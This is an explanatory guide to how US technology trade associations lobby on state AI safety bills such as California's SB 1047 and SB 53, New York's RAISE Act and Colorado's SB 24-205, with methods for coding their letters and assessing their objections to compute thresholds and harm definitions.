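# How technology trade associations testify on state AI safety bills

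## The groups that testify and the path of a state bill

A trade association is an organisation that companies fund to speak for them to lawmakers. In the United States, associations do much of this work in state capitals, where they write to legislative committees, send witnesses to hearings and meet legislators in private. Artificial intelligence became one of their main subjects between 2023 and 2025, when Congress passed no general AI safety law and state legislators drafted their own. *AI Impact Task Force Presentation* (2024), a slide deck from TechNet, one of the larger associations, counted 465 state AI bills in 2024, nearly seven times the 2023 figure. *The RAISE Act* (2025), a bulletin from MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation, counted 781 bills in 47 states by early March 2025.

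Many of these bills dealt with single harms such as election deepfakes. Four went further and drew organised opposition from the associations: California's SB 1047 and SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Colorado's SB 24-205. The Colorado law concerns discrimination in automated decisions, such as screening job applicants or pricing loans. The other three concern catastrophic risk, the chance that one of the most powerful AI models contributes to mass casualties or to damage of about a billion dollars. Because the two kinds of bill cover different companies and harms, an objection to one may not apply to the other.

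### The associations and their members

TechNet represents the technology industry in general. In 2024 it had over 90 member companies, and it showed a Colorado task force AI products from members including Google, Meta, Amazon, Intuit and Mastercard. Six of its nine offices were in state capitals. It reported working on 761 bills on all subjects in 45 states that year.

The Computer and Communications Industry Association (CCIA) is older and has a narrower membership, mostly large internet and communications companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Meta. It has separate policy managers for western and northeastern states. CCIA's *An Examination of California and New York Policy on Regulating Frontier AI* (2025), by two of these managers, describes how the association that year joined a coalition letter against SB 53, sent New York several comments on the RAISE Act, and then asked the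 governor to veto it.

Chamber of Progress, founded by a former Google policy executive, presents itself as a centre-left group, which suits the Democratic-majority legislatures where all four bills began. It often submits letters alone. In its letter on SB 1047, which staff quoted in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), the group argued that the bill would entrench the largest developers at the expense of newcomers, but praised the bill's plan for a public computing cluster.

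Several other groups are active on these or similar bills. NetChoice, whose members include Google and Meta, is best known for suing states over internet laws, so its constitutional objections deserve careful reading even when they look routine. BSA | The Software Alliance represents companies such as Microsoft and Salesforce that sell software to other businesses. It is particularly interested in how a bill divides duties between developers, who build models, and deployers, who use them on the public. The Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA) represents publishers and data companies as well as software firms, and the Consumer Technology Association (CTA), which runs the CES trade show, represents makers and sellers of electronics. The AI Alliance is a looser body that IBM and Meta launched in 2023 with universities and smaller companies. It promotes open-source AI, meaning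 models that anyone may download and modify, and its members worry most about bills that would hold developers responsible for what others do with a released model.

General business groups such as the California and Colorado chambers of commerce represent employers of every kind, including banks, hospitals and retailers. Most of these employers buy AI from other companies, so laws like Colorado's, which puts duties on deployers, affect them most. The California chamber has also led technology coalitions on bills that would directly affect very few of its members.

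Google, Meta and Amazon each belong to several of these organisations, so a long list of opponents can overstate the number of separate interests behind it. The 2024 analysis of SB 1047 lists nine organisations under "opposition", but its opening summary describes them as Chamber of Progress and one coalition, and staff quoted two letters. Membership also doesn't prove agreement, since an association's letter doesn't commit individual companies to its contents.

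### From introduction to signature

SB 53 is a good example of the path because LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) dates every step. Senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill on 7 January 2025 with text that only declared an intention to legislate. On 27 February he replaced that text with whistleblower protections and a plan for a public computing cluster. The legislature's records call such changes author's amendments, and they need no debate in committee. Private meetings probably matter most at this stage, because an author can adopt a suggestion without any public record of who made it.

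Policy committees then examine the bill's substance. The Senate committees on governmental organisation and on the judiciary each passed SB 53 by 13 votes to 0, in March and April. Before such a hearing, legislative staff write a committee analysis of the bill's contents, its recent changes and the arguments on each side, and they can quote letters that arrive in time. At the hearing, a few witnesses speak at length, and others give only their name, organisation and position. A written objection has a good chance of changing the text at this stage because the staff who read it also help draft the committee's amendments.

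The fiscal committee, which California calls Appropriations, considers what a bill would cost the state. It puts costly bills on a "suspense file" and decides the whole file in one sitting without further testimony. SB 53 went onto the file on 21 April and came off it, amended, on 23 May. Some bills never leave the file, including SB 313, a 2023 proposal for a state office of artificial intelligence. The committee can also remove a duty without much explanation. In August, the Assembly's Appropriations committee removed SB 53's requirement for outside audits, which a policy committee had added in July, as a comparison of the versions in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025) shows. A researcher who looks only at hearing testimony will miss whatever persuaded the committee.

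The full Senate passed the bill 37 to 0 on 28 May, and the Assembly then took it through the same sequence. The version the Senate passed was about whistleblowers and computing. Wiener added the safety disclosures in July, an expansion that MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025) reported at the time. The Assembly amended the text four times, the last time on the floor on 5 September, and sent it back to the privacy committee for one more vote before passing it 59 to 7. Because the text had changed, the Senate had to vote again, and eight senators opposed it.

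Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September. An association that has lost in both chambers can still write to the governor to ask for a veto. In New York it can also hope for changes to the bill, because a governor there may sign on the understanding that legislators will pass a follow-up, called a chapter amendment, on terms the two sides have agreed. The RAISE Act passed on 12 June 2025 but did not reach Governor Kathy Hochul until 9 December, according to Open States (2025), a public database of state bills. That left nearly six months for talks outside hearings.

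Colorado moves much faster. The bill history in the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) runs from 10 April 2024 to the governor's signature on 17 May. The House received SB 24-205 on 3 May, heard it in committee on 4 May and passed it on 8 May, so groups had less than a week to seek changes to the House text. Much of the lobbying came afterwards. In June the governor, the attorney general and the bill's sponsor published a letter listing parts of the new law they meant to revise. In October TechNet went through that letter point by point before the task force and made its own requests.

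### Registered positions

A group that writes or testifies usually registers a position, commonly support, support if amended, oppose unless amended, or oppose. Industry groups can register different positions on the same bill. When SB 53 came before the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection in July 2025, Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group were opposed, while the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology associations were opposed unless amended, according to committee staff in *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025).

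A group that takes the position "oppose unless amended" implies that certain changes would end its opposition. Readers can check this against the next version of the bill and the group's next letter, although no rule requires the group to withdraw its opposition. Plain opposition gives readers less to check, though a letter with that label may still propose exact wording. Readers also can't tell from the label who is objecting or why. For example, the first opponent in the Colorado General Assembly's (2024) summary of the House hearing on SB 24-205 was a witness for the Colorado AFL-CIO, a federation of labour unions.

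The word "sponsor" means different things in different states. In California, a bill's sponsor is often an outside organisation that promotes it, while the legislator who carries the bill is its author. SB 53 had three such sponsors, including the youth-led group Encode Justice. In Colorado and New York, the sponsor is the legislator.

### What the four bills required

The three bills on catastrophic risk target frontier models, the largest general-purpose AI systems, which they identify mainly by a compute threshold. A model is covered if its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. SB 1047 also regulated computing clusters able to perform 10^20 operations per second. Such a cluster would take just under 12 days to reach the threshold at full speed, and longer in practice because real clusters do not sustain that speed. Encode Justice, which supported SB 1047, wrote in spring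 2024 that a training run at this scale would cost $100 million or more and that no public model had yet reached it.

The number is convenient for legislators because a developer can estimate it before training starts. But it measures the size of the training effort, and only indirectly how dangerous the resulting model is. CCIA objects that small companies can also build risky models.

**SB 1047.** Wiener introduced this bill on 7 February 2024. The version in the State of California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training a covered model whether it could reasonably exclude hazardous capabilities, such as helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties, and, if so, to certify this under penalty of perjury. A developer that could not exclude them had to secure the model against theft, be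 able to shut it down completely, follow a written safety protocol, and not train the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Developers had to report safety incidents to a new state office within 72 hours. Penalties could reach 10 per cent of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and 30 per cent for later violations. The legislature passed an amended version, and Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe but wanted rules "informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities", and convened an expert working group.

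**SB 53**, Wiener's second bill, imposed no requirements when he introduced it. It grew as the working group reported, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) found key elements of the group's report in the final text. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the Legislature's last analysis (California Legislature, 2025). The law also protects employees who raise concerns and caps penalties at $1 million per violation. It took effect on 1 January 2026.

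**The RAISE Act.** New York Assemblymember Alex Bores introduced the bill in March 2025, modelling it on SB 1047. It would have required large developers to publish a safety plan, hire outside auditors every year, protect whistleblowers and report safety incidents within 72 hours. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with penalties of up to 5 per cent of compute costs for a first violation and 15 per cent for later ones. The version Hochul signed in December 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), no longer included the audits or the whistleblower section. In her signing memorandum, she objected to obligations "without adequate specificity", a phrase quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). On 27 March 2026 she signed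 the chapter amendment, which repealed the December text and replaced it with a law much closer to SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the new maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of those in the December text. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

**SB 24-205.** Senator Robert Rodriguez's bill in Colorado had no compute threshold and covered "high-risk" systems that help to make consequential decisions about people in areas such as employment, housing, lending, insurance and health care. As introduced, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), it required developers and deployers to use reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination from 1 July 2025. Deployers had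 to assess each system's impact and notify the people subject to its decisions. During the first year, companies had 60 days to cure a violation if the attorney general thought a cure possible. Governor Jared Polis signed the bill in May 2024 while expressing "reservations", according to EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026). The enacted text delayed the start to February 2026, and legislators later delayed it to 30 June 2026. Before the duties took effect, Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) says the new law replaces the duty of reasonable care with requirements for documentation and consumer notices, and a right to correct personal data and request human review. "I was maybe a little bit ahead of my time," Rodriguez told reporters, in CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI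 regulation bill to replace 2024 law* (2026). The new duties start on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) warned in May that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI could delay them.

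## Collecting the testimony and coding it

To judge an association's letter, a reader also needs the version of the bill it addresses, the association's other letters, and the changes legislators made afterwards. States spread these documents across several websites, and some never appear online.

### Finding the documents

Committee analyses are the best place to start. The most useful one for SB 53 is the analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) for its hearing on 11 September. Staff listed thirteen changes that legislators had made since July "to address opposition concerns". They also warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions, because the latest amendments had appeared only the week before. A position in an analysis can therefore be out of date and is worth checking against the group's next letter.

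Most letters are on the associations' own websites. A coalition letter is often on the site of a member that didn't write it, so it helps to search the site of every group that signed. For example, CCIA's site has the letter that CalChamber (2024), the California Chamber of Commerce, led against SB 1047 on 26 March 2024, and one that TechNet (2026) led against SB 300, a California bill on companion chatbots. SIIA's site has a follow-up coalition letter on SB 1047, *SB 1047 Sen. Approps. Coalition Oppose* (2024), dated 8 May.

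California letters usually name the version of the bill they address. The March letter on SB 1047 opposes the bill "as amended March 20, 2024", and the May letter opposes the April 30 version. Anyone who ignores these dates may check an objection against text that legislators had already replaced.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Bill Summary For SB24-205* (2024) lists the name, organisation and position of each of the 17 witnesses at the House hearing on 4 May. Eleven wanted amendments, including the witnesses for TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce. Four opposed the bill, one supported it and one was neutral. The summary also includes the written testimony, two amendments and the votes, but it leaves out the witnesses' arguments, which a researcher has to get from the recording. For California, the news organisation CalMatters runs Digital Democracy, a site with video and searchable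 transcripts of hearings. New York committees seldom take testimony on a single bill, so letters, lobbying filings and news reports make up more of the record there.

Some documents never pass through a committee. The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) wrote to Governor Newsom on 12 August 2025 to object to SB 53's audit requirement while the bill was still in the Assembly. Others date from after a bill's signing, such as the slides TechNet showed Colorado's task force five months after SB 24-205 became law.

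### Entering each objection in a table

A letter usually contains several objections, and each needs its own row because legislators may accept one and reject another. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) takes a similar approach to comments on US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rules. It tracks individual duties, such as a deadline or a reporting requirement, because an agency can keep one duty word for word and rewrite another.

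The example below comes from a letter on SB 53 that BSA (2025) sent to the Assembly's Appropriations committee. It concerns model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who copies the weights has a working copy of the model.

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Document | BSA letter, 21 August 2025; registered position: oppose |
| Provision | Definition of "critical safety incident", the part on unauthorised access to model weights |
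| Objection | If a clerical error briefly gave an employee access to the weights, the company would have to report it even if the employee changed nothing |
| Replacement text offered | None |
| Later change | In the version of 5 September, unauthorised access counts only if it results in death or bodily injury |
| Later position | Unknown; staff did not mention BSA when they summarised the groups' positions on 11 September |

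The amendment covers the clerical error but goes much further than that example required. Legislators could have exempted only accidental access by a developer's own staff. Under the text they adopted, a company whose weights are stolen has no duty to report the theft under this part of the definition unless someone is killed or injured. The table should record whether a change gave a group less than, about the same as, or more than it asked for. In this case nobody can be sure, because BSA proposed no wording.

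Other rows from the same letter have different outcomes. BSA called the 15-day deadline for reporting incidents unreasonable, but legislators kept it. It also called the outside audits planned for 2030 premature, and legislators removed them. Finally, BSA wrote that a single national law would be the most effective approach. This is the patchwork argument, the claim that only the federal government should set the rules. The provision column for that row is blank because the argument isn't about a specific provision, and no amendment to SB 53 could have addressed it.

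The column for replacement text matters because a group's objection is easy to check when the group also proposes new wording. Conley's *How Do Lobbyists Influence Bills in State Legislatures?*, from the Scholars Strategy Network, distinguishes attempts to kill a bill from "constructive lobbying", in which lobbyists help a legislator pass the bill in a modified form. Conley argues that when lobbyists are willing to work on a bill, legislators are reassured about their intentions and information.

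The last column often needs more than one word. In a letter that CCIA (2025) led on AB 1064, a California bill on children's use of AI, the coalition thanked legislators for amendments that "generally improve" the text but said it remained opposed. Entering only "oppose" or only "amendments accepted" would leave out part of that position.

Coders filling in the column on later changes need a rule that separates a real change from an edit to the wording. Fan and Yao asked whether a company would have to do anything differently under the new text. Working separately, they disagreed on only 6 of 150 pairs of old and new duties, which suggests that other people could apply the question consistently too. Having two people code a table on a state bill separately is a safeguard that takes little effort.

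A language model can speed up part of this work. *When Models Disagree* (Najera, Moon and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 1,260 public comments about a federal food-stamp rule and checked their answers against 150 comments that people had labelled. The models identified whether a comment supported or opposed the rule with 93 to 96 per cent accuracy. But they sorted the arguments very differently. One produced an average of 137 themes and another 237, and the labels hardly overlapped. Some of that gap may come from different names for the same theme, but a model is still safer for recording a group's position than for grouping objections into themes.

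### Three ways to infer influence

The simplest method is to compare what a group asked for with what it got. Judge-Lord did this for federal rules in *Policy Influence* by taking a random sample and coding by hand whether each lobbying coalition got the outcome it sought. The method can show that a group tends to get the text it wants, but not that the group caused the result, because legislators may have already planned the change or someone else may have asked for it.

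The coding also needs a baseline, since a lot of text changes whether or not anyone objects to it. Fan and Yao matched about 70,000 comments to 12,243 proposed duties in EPA rules. Commenters addressed fewer than 6 per cent of the duties, although the matching software may have missed some comments. The agency revised 69 per cent of the duties that at least five commenters addressed, but it also revised 51.5 per cent of the rest. Within a single rulemaking, the difference could not be distinguished from chance. Duties with at least one opponent changed about as often as duties with at least one supporter.

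The baseline depends heavily on how the coder counts. Leahey's *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule* reported far more turnover than Fan and Yao, who found that almost half the duties stayed the same and under 2 per cent disappeared. Leahey matched duties by grammatical structure, which can miss a duty that an agency has reworded without changing what it does. For a state bill, the practical answer is to add rows for provisions that nobody criticised. If legislators changed eight of the ten provisions that associations criticised and eight of ten that they ignored, the letters explain very little of the change.

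Success also depends on the kind of request. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* examined federal rules with large economic effects and found that agencies made changes on 42 per cent of the issues commenters raised. Requests to clarify language succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change policy did so much less often. Agencies answered objections about a rule's legal basis in the most detail but rarely changed policy in response. A group with a high success rate may therefore have asked mostly for small changes.

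Another method is to search later versions of a bill for wording from a letter. A long, distinctive phrase that appears first in the letter and then in an amendment is good evidence that someone copied it. But the letter's author may have taken the phrase from another state's law, or from a draft that the legislator's staff had circulated. The method also fails when legislators delete something, because a deletion leaves no new words to match. It would find no trace of BSA's objections to SB 53, since BSA proposed no wording and legislators deleted the audit requirement.

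Software that scores how similar two texts are has a related weakness. Fan and Yao checked such a program against their own reading of 116 heavily discussed duties. The program labelled 58 as merely edited, but they agreed on only 15, and the rest of the 58 had changed in ways that would alter what companies did. A program could make the same mistake with the phrase about death or bodily injury in SB 53, because the phrase leaves most of the definition intact.

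The most demanding method is to put dated documents in order and ask what each person knew at each point. SB 53's audit requirement, added to the bill in July 2025 and removed in August, is a good example. CTA objected to it on 12 August and BSA on 21 August. According to LegiScan, the Appropriations committee passed the amended bill on 29 August. Two weeks later, the privacy committee's staff listed the deletion first among the changes that addressed opposition concerns.

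That sentence from staff is much stronger evidence than the dates alone because it gives a motive. But staff credit the opposition as a whole, and several groups disliked the audits. The dates also fit other explanations. For example, Senator Wiener may have accepted the deletion because he needed the signature of a governor who had vetoed his previous bill. Dates are most decisive when they rule out a cause. A letter can't have caused an amendment that came before it, although an earlier meeting might have.

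### Studies of public comments and hearings

Researchers have studied federal rulemaking more closely than state bills because agencies publish the comments they receive. In *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026) collected comments from 40 federal dockets on AI, which are the public files for proposed rules or requests for information. They excluded duplicates, supplementary material and comments under two pages, which reduced the set from 13,698 comments to 2,664. They used a language model to extract every source that a commenter cited, and compared types of commenter while holding comment length equal.

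A business comment of typical length cited about four sources. Universities cited 2.4 times as many, civil society groups 2.3 times as many, and trade associations and coalitions 1.7 times as many. Compared with businesses, the associations cited legal sources at more than three times the rate and government documents at more than twice the rate, but they cited about as much research. Coders should therefore keep an association's letters separate from its members' letters. Citation counts don't measure quality, and Tran and colleagues did not examine how commenters used their sources. They also couldn't test influence, because many of the dockets have not led to a rule.

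The finding suggests that a quick way to check a letter on a state bill is to look at what its footnotes support. BSA's six-page letter on SB 53 has two footnotes, one listing BSA's members and the other citing BSA's own paper on uses of AI. The letter's prediction that companies would report too many incidents rests on the bill's wording and the clerical-error example. That may be enough for an objection to a definition, which a reader can check against the bill's text, but it would be weak support for a claim about costs or jobs.

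Tran and colleagues also describe Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), a study of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to public comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies do this to build a record that will hold up in court while keeping control of the policy.

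The rates in these studies don't carry over to state legislatures. Federal law requires agencies to consider comments, and courts can review whether they did. State legislators can ignore a letter without explanation, and committee staff quote letters mainly to inform members. A bill also goes through many versions in a few months, with votes and bargaining at each stage. Love's distinction between acknowledging a comment and acting on it still applies. When staff quote an association, they show that they read its letter, but only a comparison of the bill's versions can show whether the text changed.

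Spoken testimony needs a different approach, because witnesses often argue about AI in general. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) analysed 15 hours of testimony from six US Senate hearings on AI oversight in 2023 and 2024. It sorted statements of one to six lines into themes and found three that industry witnesses and senators shared: AI's enormous benefits, its inevitability, and the need for American companies to lead. Senators sometimes repeated a claim without its qualifications. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said current systems could not yet help cure cancer, but at a later hearing Senator Richard Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's productive uses.

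Leach's evidence of influence is limited, because senators could have picked up these ideas from the news or from each other, and Leach did not compare their views before and after the hearings. Industry's share of the witnesses is also unclear, since Leach counts 21 witnesses in one place but puts the share at "ten of sixteen" in another. Coding testimony by recurring theme is still useful for state hearings, because it captures witnesses who say only that a bill threatens innovation, whom a table organized by provision would miss.

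### Studies of state legislatures

*Does Lobbying Affect Bill Advancement?* (Butler and Miller 2022) examines lobbying and the fate of bills in Colorado, Nebraska and Wisconsin, where groups must report which bills they lobby on and what position they take. These reports let Butler and Miller study every bill, including those that died early. Lobbying predicted what happened to a bill, especially when groups lobbied against it. It strongly predicted which bills reached the agenda, but it did not win the votes of the committee members who handled them.

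Lobbyists may choose fights they expect to win, so the data can't fully show whether lobbying causes the outcomes. Still, the result suggests that studying only famous bills can mislead. SB 1047, SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 24-205 all passed their legislatures. A sample of such bills leaves out the ones that associations stopped before a hearing, and opposition may work best at that stage.

*The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) reports four field experiments in two state legislatures between 2016 and 2018. In one, a citizen advocate and a legislative staff member gave the same information about veterans' bills to randomly chosen legislators. Legislators who heard from neither cosponsored 16.3 per cent of the bills, compared with 13.5 per cent for those assigned to the advocate and 26.7 per cent for those assigned to the staff member. After adjusting for which bills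 each legislator heard about, the paper estimates the staff member's effect at about 4 percentage points.

In the other experiments, professional lobbyists, including the president of a trade association for colleges, emailed legislators and asked them to tweet support for a student aid programme. None of the legislators did. Tweets are a crude measure, and these lobbyists wanted public support for spending, while AI associations mostly want to change a bill's text or defeat it. Still, the results are consistent with Butler and Miller's. If information persuades legislators more when it comes from staff, an association may do best by persuading the staff who write the committee analysis and draft the amendments.

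### What the public record omits

Private negotiation often begins before a bill has a number. Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch* (October 2025) reports that Assemblymember Alex Bores gave leading AI companies an early draft about a year earlier and a second in December 2024. He said that some groups had offered "very substantive engagement", while others, including venture capital groups in California, had declined to exchange redlines (marked-up copies of the text) and later spent money to defeat the bill. As the bill's author, Bores had reason to criticise its opponents, but if his account is right, the bill as introduced in March 2025 may already have included concessions, which a comparison starting from that text would miss.

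Spending is better documented, but the records are incomplete. Transformer found that the American Innovators Network, a lobbying group backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, had signed contracts worth more than $250,000 to lobby in New York in 2025. The group also spent more than $100,000 on digital ads against the RAISE Act and other bills from early June. Some of its Facebook ads gave viewers a form letter to send to the governor's office, so a count of letters from the public may partly reflect ad spending. Lobbying filings can show the size and purpose of a contract, but not which words a lobbyist asked a legislator to change.

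Most readers see only excerpts of the letters. Staff who have dozens of letters to summarise may quote a paragraph from one and list only the sender's name for another. A short quotation can omit the replacement wording that would show whether an amendment could resolve a group's objection, or the sentence in which the group said it would still oppose an amended bill. The full letter may be on a signatory's website, and if it isn't, the committee's staff may be able to supply a copy from the bill file.

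## Checking objections to definitions

Objections to definitions concern which models and companies a bill covers and which harms count. They are easier to check than predictions about jobs or costs, because anyone can apply the bill's wording to a real or hypothetical model.

### Whether a fixed compute threshold goes out of date

In a coalition letter against SB 1047, CCIA (2024) and other groups predicted that thresholds such as 10^26 operations "will become obsolete within a year". The strongest argument for this objection is that the technology changes faster than a legislature can update the number in a statute.

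A compute threshold can become outdated in two ways, though. If developers use more compute every year, the threshold will eventually cover ordinary models and should rise. If they learn to get the same results from less compute, dangerous models will fall below it and it should be lowered. The coalition did not say which it expected or propose a different threshold.

The bill already tried to keep its compute threshold from becoming outdated. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as a 2024 model trained with 10^26 operations. The coalition objected to that clause too, arguing that developers would have "little to no certainty" about what it meant. Both complaints are reasonable, but fixing one makes the other worse, because a performance test stays current but is less clear than a fixed number. A group that makes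 both complaints should be able to say which problem it would rather accept.

Legislators kept the 10^26-operation threshold in SB 53 in 2025. Better evidence on whether it is still suitable came on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a response by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist for common limits on AI development. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), Kaplan stated that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that set performance records, used fewer than 10^26 operations. He credited rapid progress in algorithms.

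SB 53 counts the operations used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes, according to the enacted text reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). A model that took 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 in later reinforcement learning would total 1.1 × 10^26 and cross the threshold. Kaplan's count also seems to include later training. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, cites a clarification by Anthropic's Sam McCandlish that the figure includes training after the first stage. Most of the year's Claude models are therefore probably not frontier models under California law.

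The practical effect depends on what else the company has trained. Suppose a developer with $2 billion in annual revenue has one model that took 3 × 10^26 operations to train and another that took 6 × 10^25. The first model makes the company a frontier developer, and the definition has no provision for losing that status. The company must publish a safety framework, but only for the first model. It doesn't have to publish a transparency report when it releases the second. If thieves stole the second model's weights and people died as a result, the law would encourage but not require the company to report the theft. The second model can't legally pose a "catastrophic risk", because the statute defines that as a risk from a frontier model. A company that had only models like the second, and no plans for a larger one, would have no duties under these provisions.

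Anthropic is probably still a frontier developer. Kaplan's statement was about most of its models, and a commenter on backslashN's post guessed that the largest ones used more than 10^26 operations.

The gap in coverage is wider than it would have been under the version of SB 53 that BSA criticised in August 2025. Under that version, a developer with one model above the threshold would also have had duties for its other foundation models (models with general abilities that people can adapt to many tasks). In September, legislators limited the duties to frontier models as a concession to opponents, which made the threshold's age matter more.

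The enacted text also leaves out distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's output. The smaller model can inherit some of the larger one's ability, but the larger model's operations do not clearly count towards the smaller one's total.

The faster training becomes more efficient, the sooner the threshold becomes outdated. In *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, the Reason Foundation put the historical rate at one doubling of efficiency every 16 months and warned that a fixed threshold would miss strong new models and still catch old, inefficient ones. At that rate, a result that took 10^26 operations in March 2024 would take about a quarter as many in December 2026, because 33 months is just over two doublings. The commenter on backslashN's post guessed that new techniques in 2026 alone had brought roughly a threefold gain, so recent progress may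 be much faster.

The coalition was right that the threshold would become outdated, but it probably put the date too early. Kaplan's statement is about models from 2026 and doesn't suggest that the threshold was already obsolete by March 2025. An association that repeats the objection now has good evidence for it. That evidence favours a lower threshold or an additional test, so it's worth checking whether the association asks for either.

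### Whether size is a guide to risk

The March 2024 coalition also argued that SB 1047 treated size as risk, which made its definition both too broad and too narrow, because small models can be dangerous and large ones harmless. By September 2025 the California Chamber of Commerce, CCIA and TechNet were making a similar argument about the size of companies. In a letter on SB 53 that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted at length, they wrote that small entities can develop risky models with abilities similar to those of large developers' models. They gave the Chinese company DeepSeek as an example.

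This objection had good support. Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment and Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley led the working group that Governor Newsom convened after his veto. Its final report, in June 2025, called generic developer-level thresholds "generally undesirable given the current AI landscape". The group reasoned that such thresholds may miss important small developers, for which it also cited DeepSeek, and may cover very large companies from other industries that are only exploring AI. In his veto message, Newsom had made a related point about models, writing that smaller, specialised ones might prove as dangerous as those SB 1047 covered, or more so.

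The group's second reason is a weak objection to SB 53, because the law uses revenue only in combination with compute. A bank with $50 billion in revenue has no duties under the law unless it trains a model with more than 10^26 operations. The first reason does apply, but less than the associations suggested. Smaller frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report and report critical safety incidents, and they may not make materially false statements about catastrophic risk. The associations had written that the bill covered models above the compute threshold only if the developer had at least $500 million in annual revenue. Smaller developers are exempt from the safety framework and the risk assessments. Staff also described the civil penalty as applying to large frontier developers, so the associations were nearly right about enforcement.

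DeepSeek is a poor example for their argument because its best-known models would be outside the law even without the revenue floor. The company's published training time for V3, the model on which it built R1, implies well under 10^26 operations. To cover R1, legislators would have to lower the compute threshold or base coverage on tests of what models can do. In the passages that staff quoted, the associations asked for "a risk-based framework for all frontier models", which would not obviously do either.

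Legislators accepted part of the objection. In SB 53's findings, they wrote that they aimed to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. They also acknowledged that these companies' models may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need another law.

Other letters warn that frontier bills would burden startups. In its letter of 11 March 2024, Chamber of Progress (2024) argued that SB 1047 would entrench the largest developers because it gave special treatment to their existing models and to "derivative" models that others build on them. A newcomer that trained a model from scratch would get no such treatment. Training at that scale costs so much that the bill would have burdened few startups, but those few would have been the ones best placed to challenge the incumbents.

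A small company can build a dangerous model, and the fixed costs of compliance take a larger share of a small company's budget. Both claims can be true, but the first is a reason to remove an exemption for small developers and the second is a reason to enlarge it. A group could consistently hold both if it wanted duties that depend on a model's tested abilities and cost little to meet. The letters on SB 1047 and SB 53 do not propose usable wording for such duties.

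SB 53 shows how the two claims can conflict. Staff listed an increase in the revenue floor from $100 million to $500 million among the changes that answered the opposition, while the three associations were complaining that the bill didn't cover small developers. CCIA members such as Google, Meta and Amazon have revenues far above both figures, so the floor only affects whether their smaller rivals have the same duties. The objection may still be valid, but this is a reason to ask the associations in writing whether they would drop their opposition if the floor were removed.

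Anthropic, which supported SB 53, defended the exemption by arguing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models. Its own figures on training compute weaken that argument, because if record-setting models need fewer operations, more companies can afford to train one.

### Whether the harm terms are too vague to follow

The version of SB 1047 that the coalition opposed defined a "hazardous capability" as a model's ability to enable certain harms in a way that would be significantly more difficult without the model. The harms included the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and threats of "comparable severity". An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had modified the model to demonstrate it. To make a "positive safety determination", a developer had to rule out that its model had such a capability or "may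 come close" to one, allowing for "a reasonable margin for safety".

The coalition asked how close counts as close and what margin is reasonable. Chamber of Progress said that developers would have to guard against every conceivable harm, including those that third parties caused. These are fair criticisms, because a developer could not know in advance how a court would answer either question. The coalition also called the bill a "catch-22" that stopped frontier training altogether, arguing that developers could not train a model until they had judged it and could not judge it without testing it. That was wrong, because a developer that could not rule out a hazardous capability could still train the model if it followed the bill's safeguards and no unreasonable risk remained.

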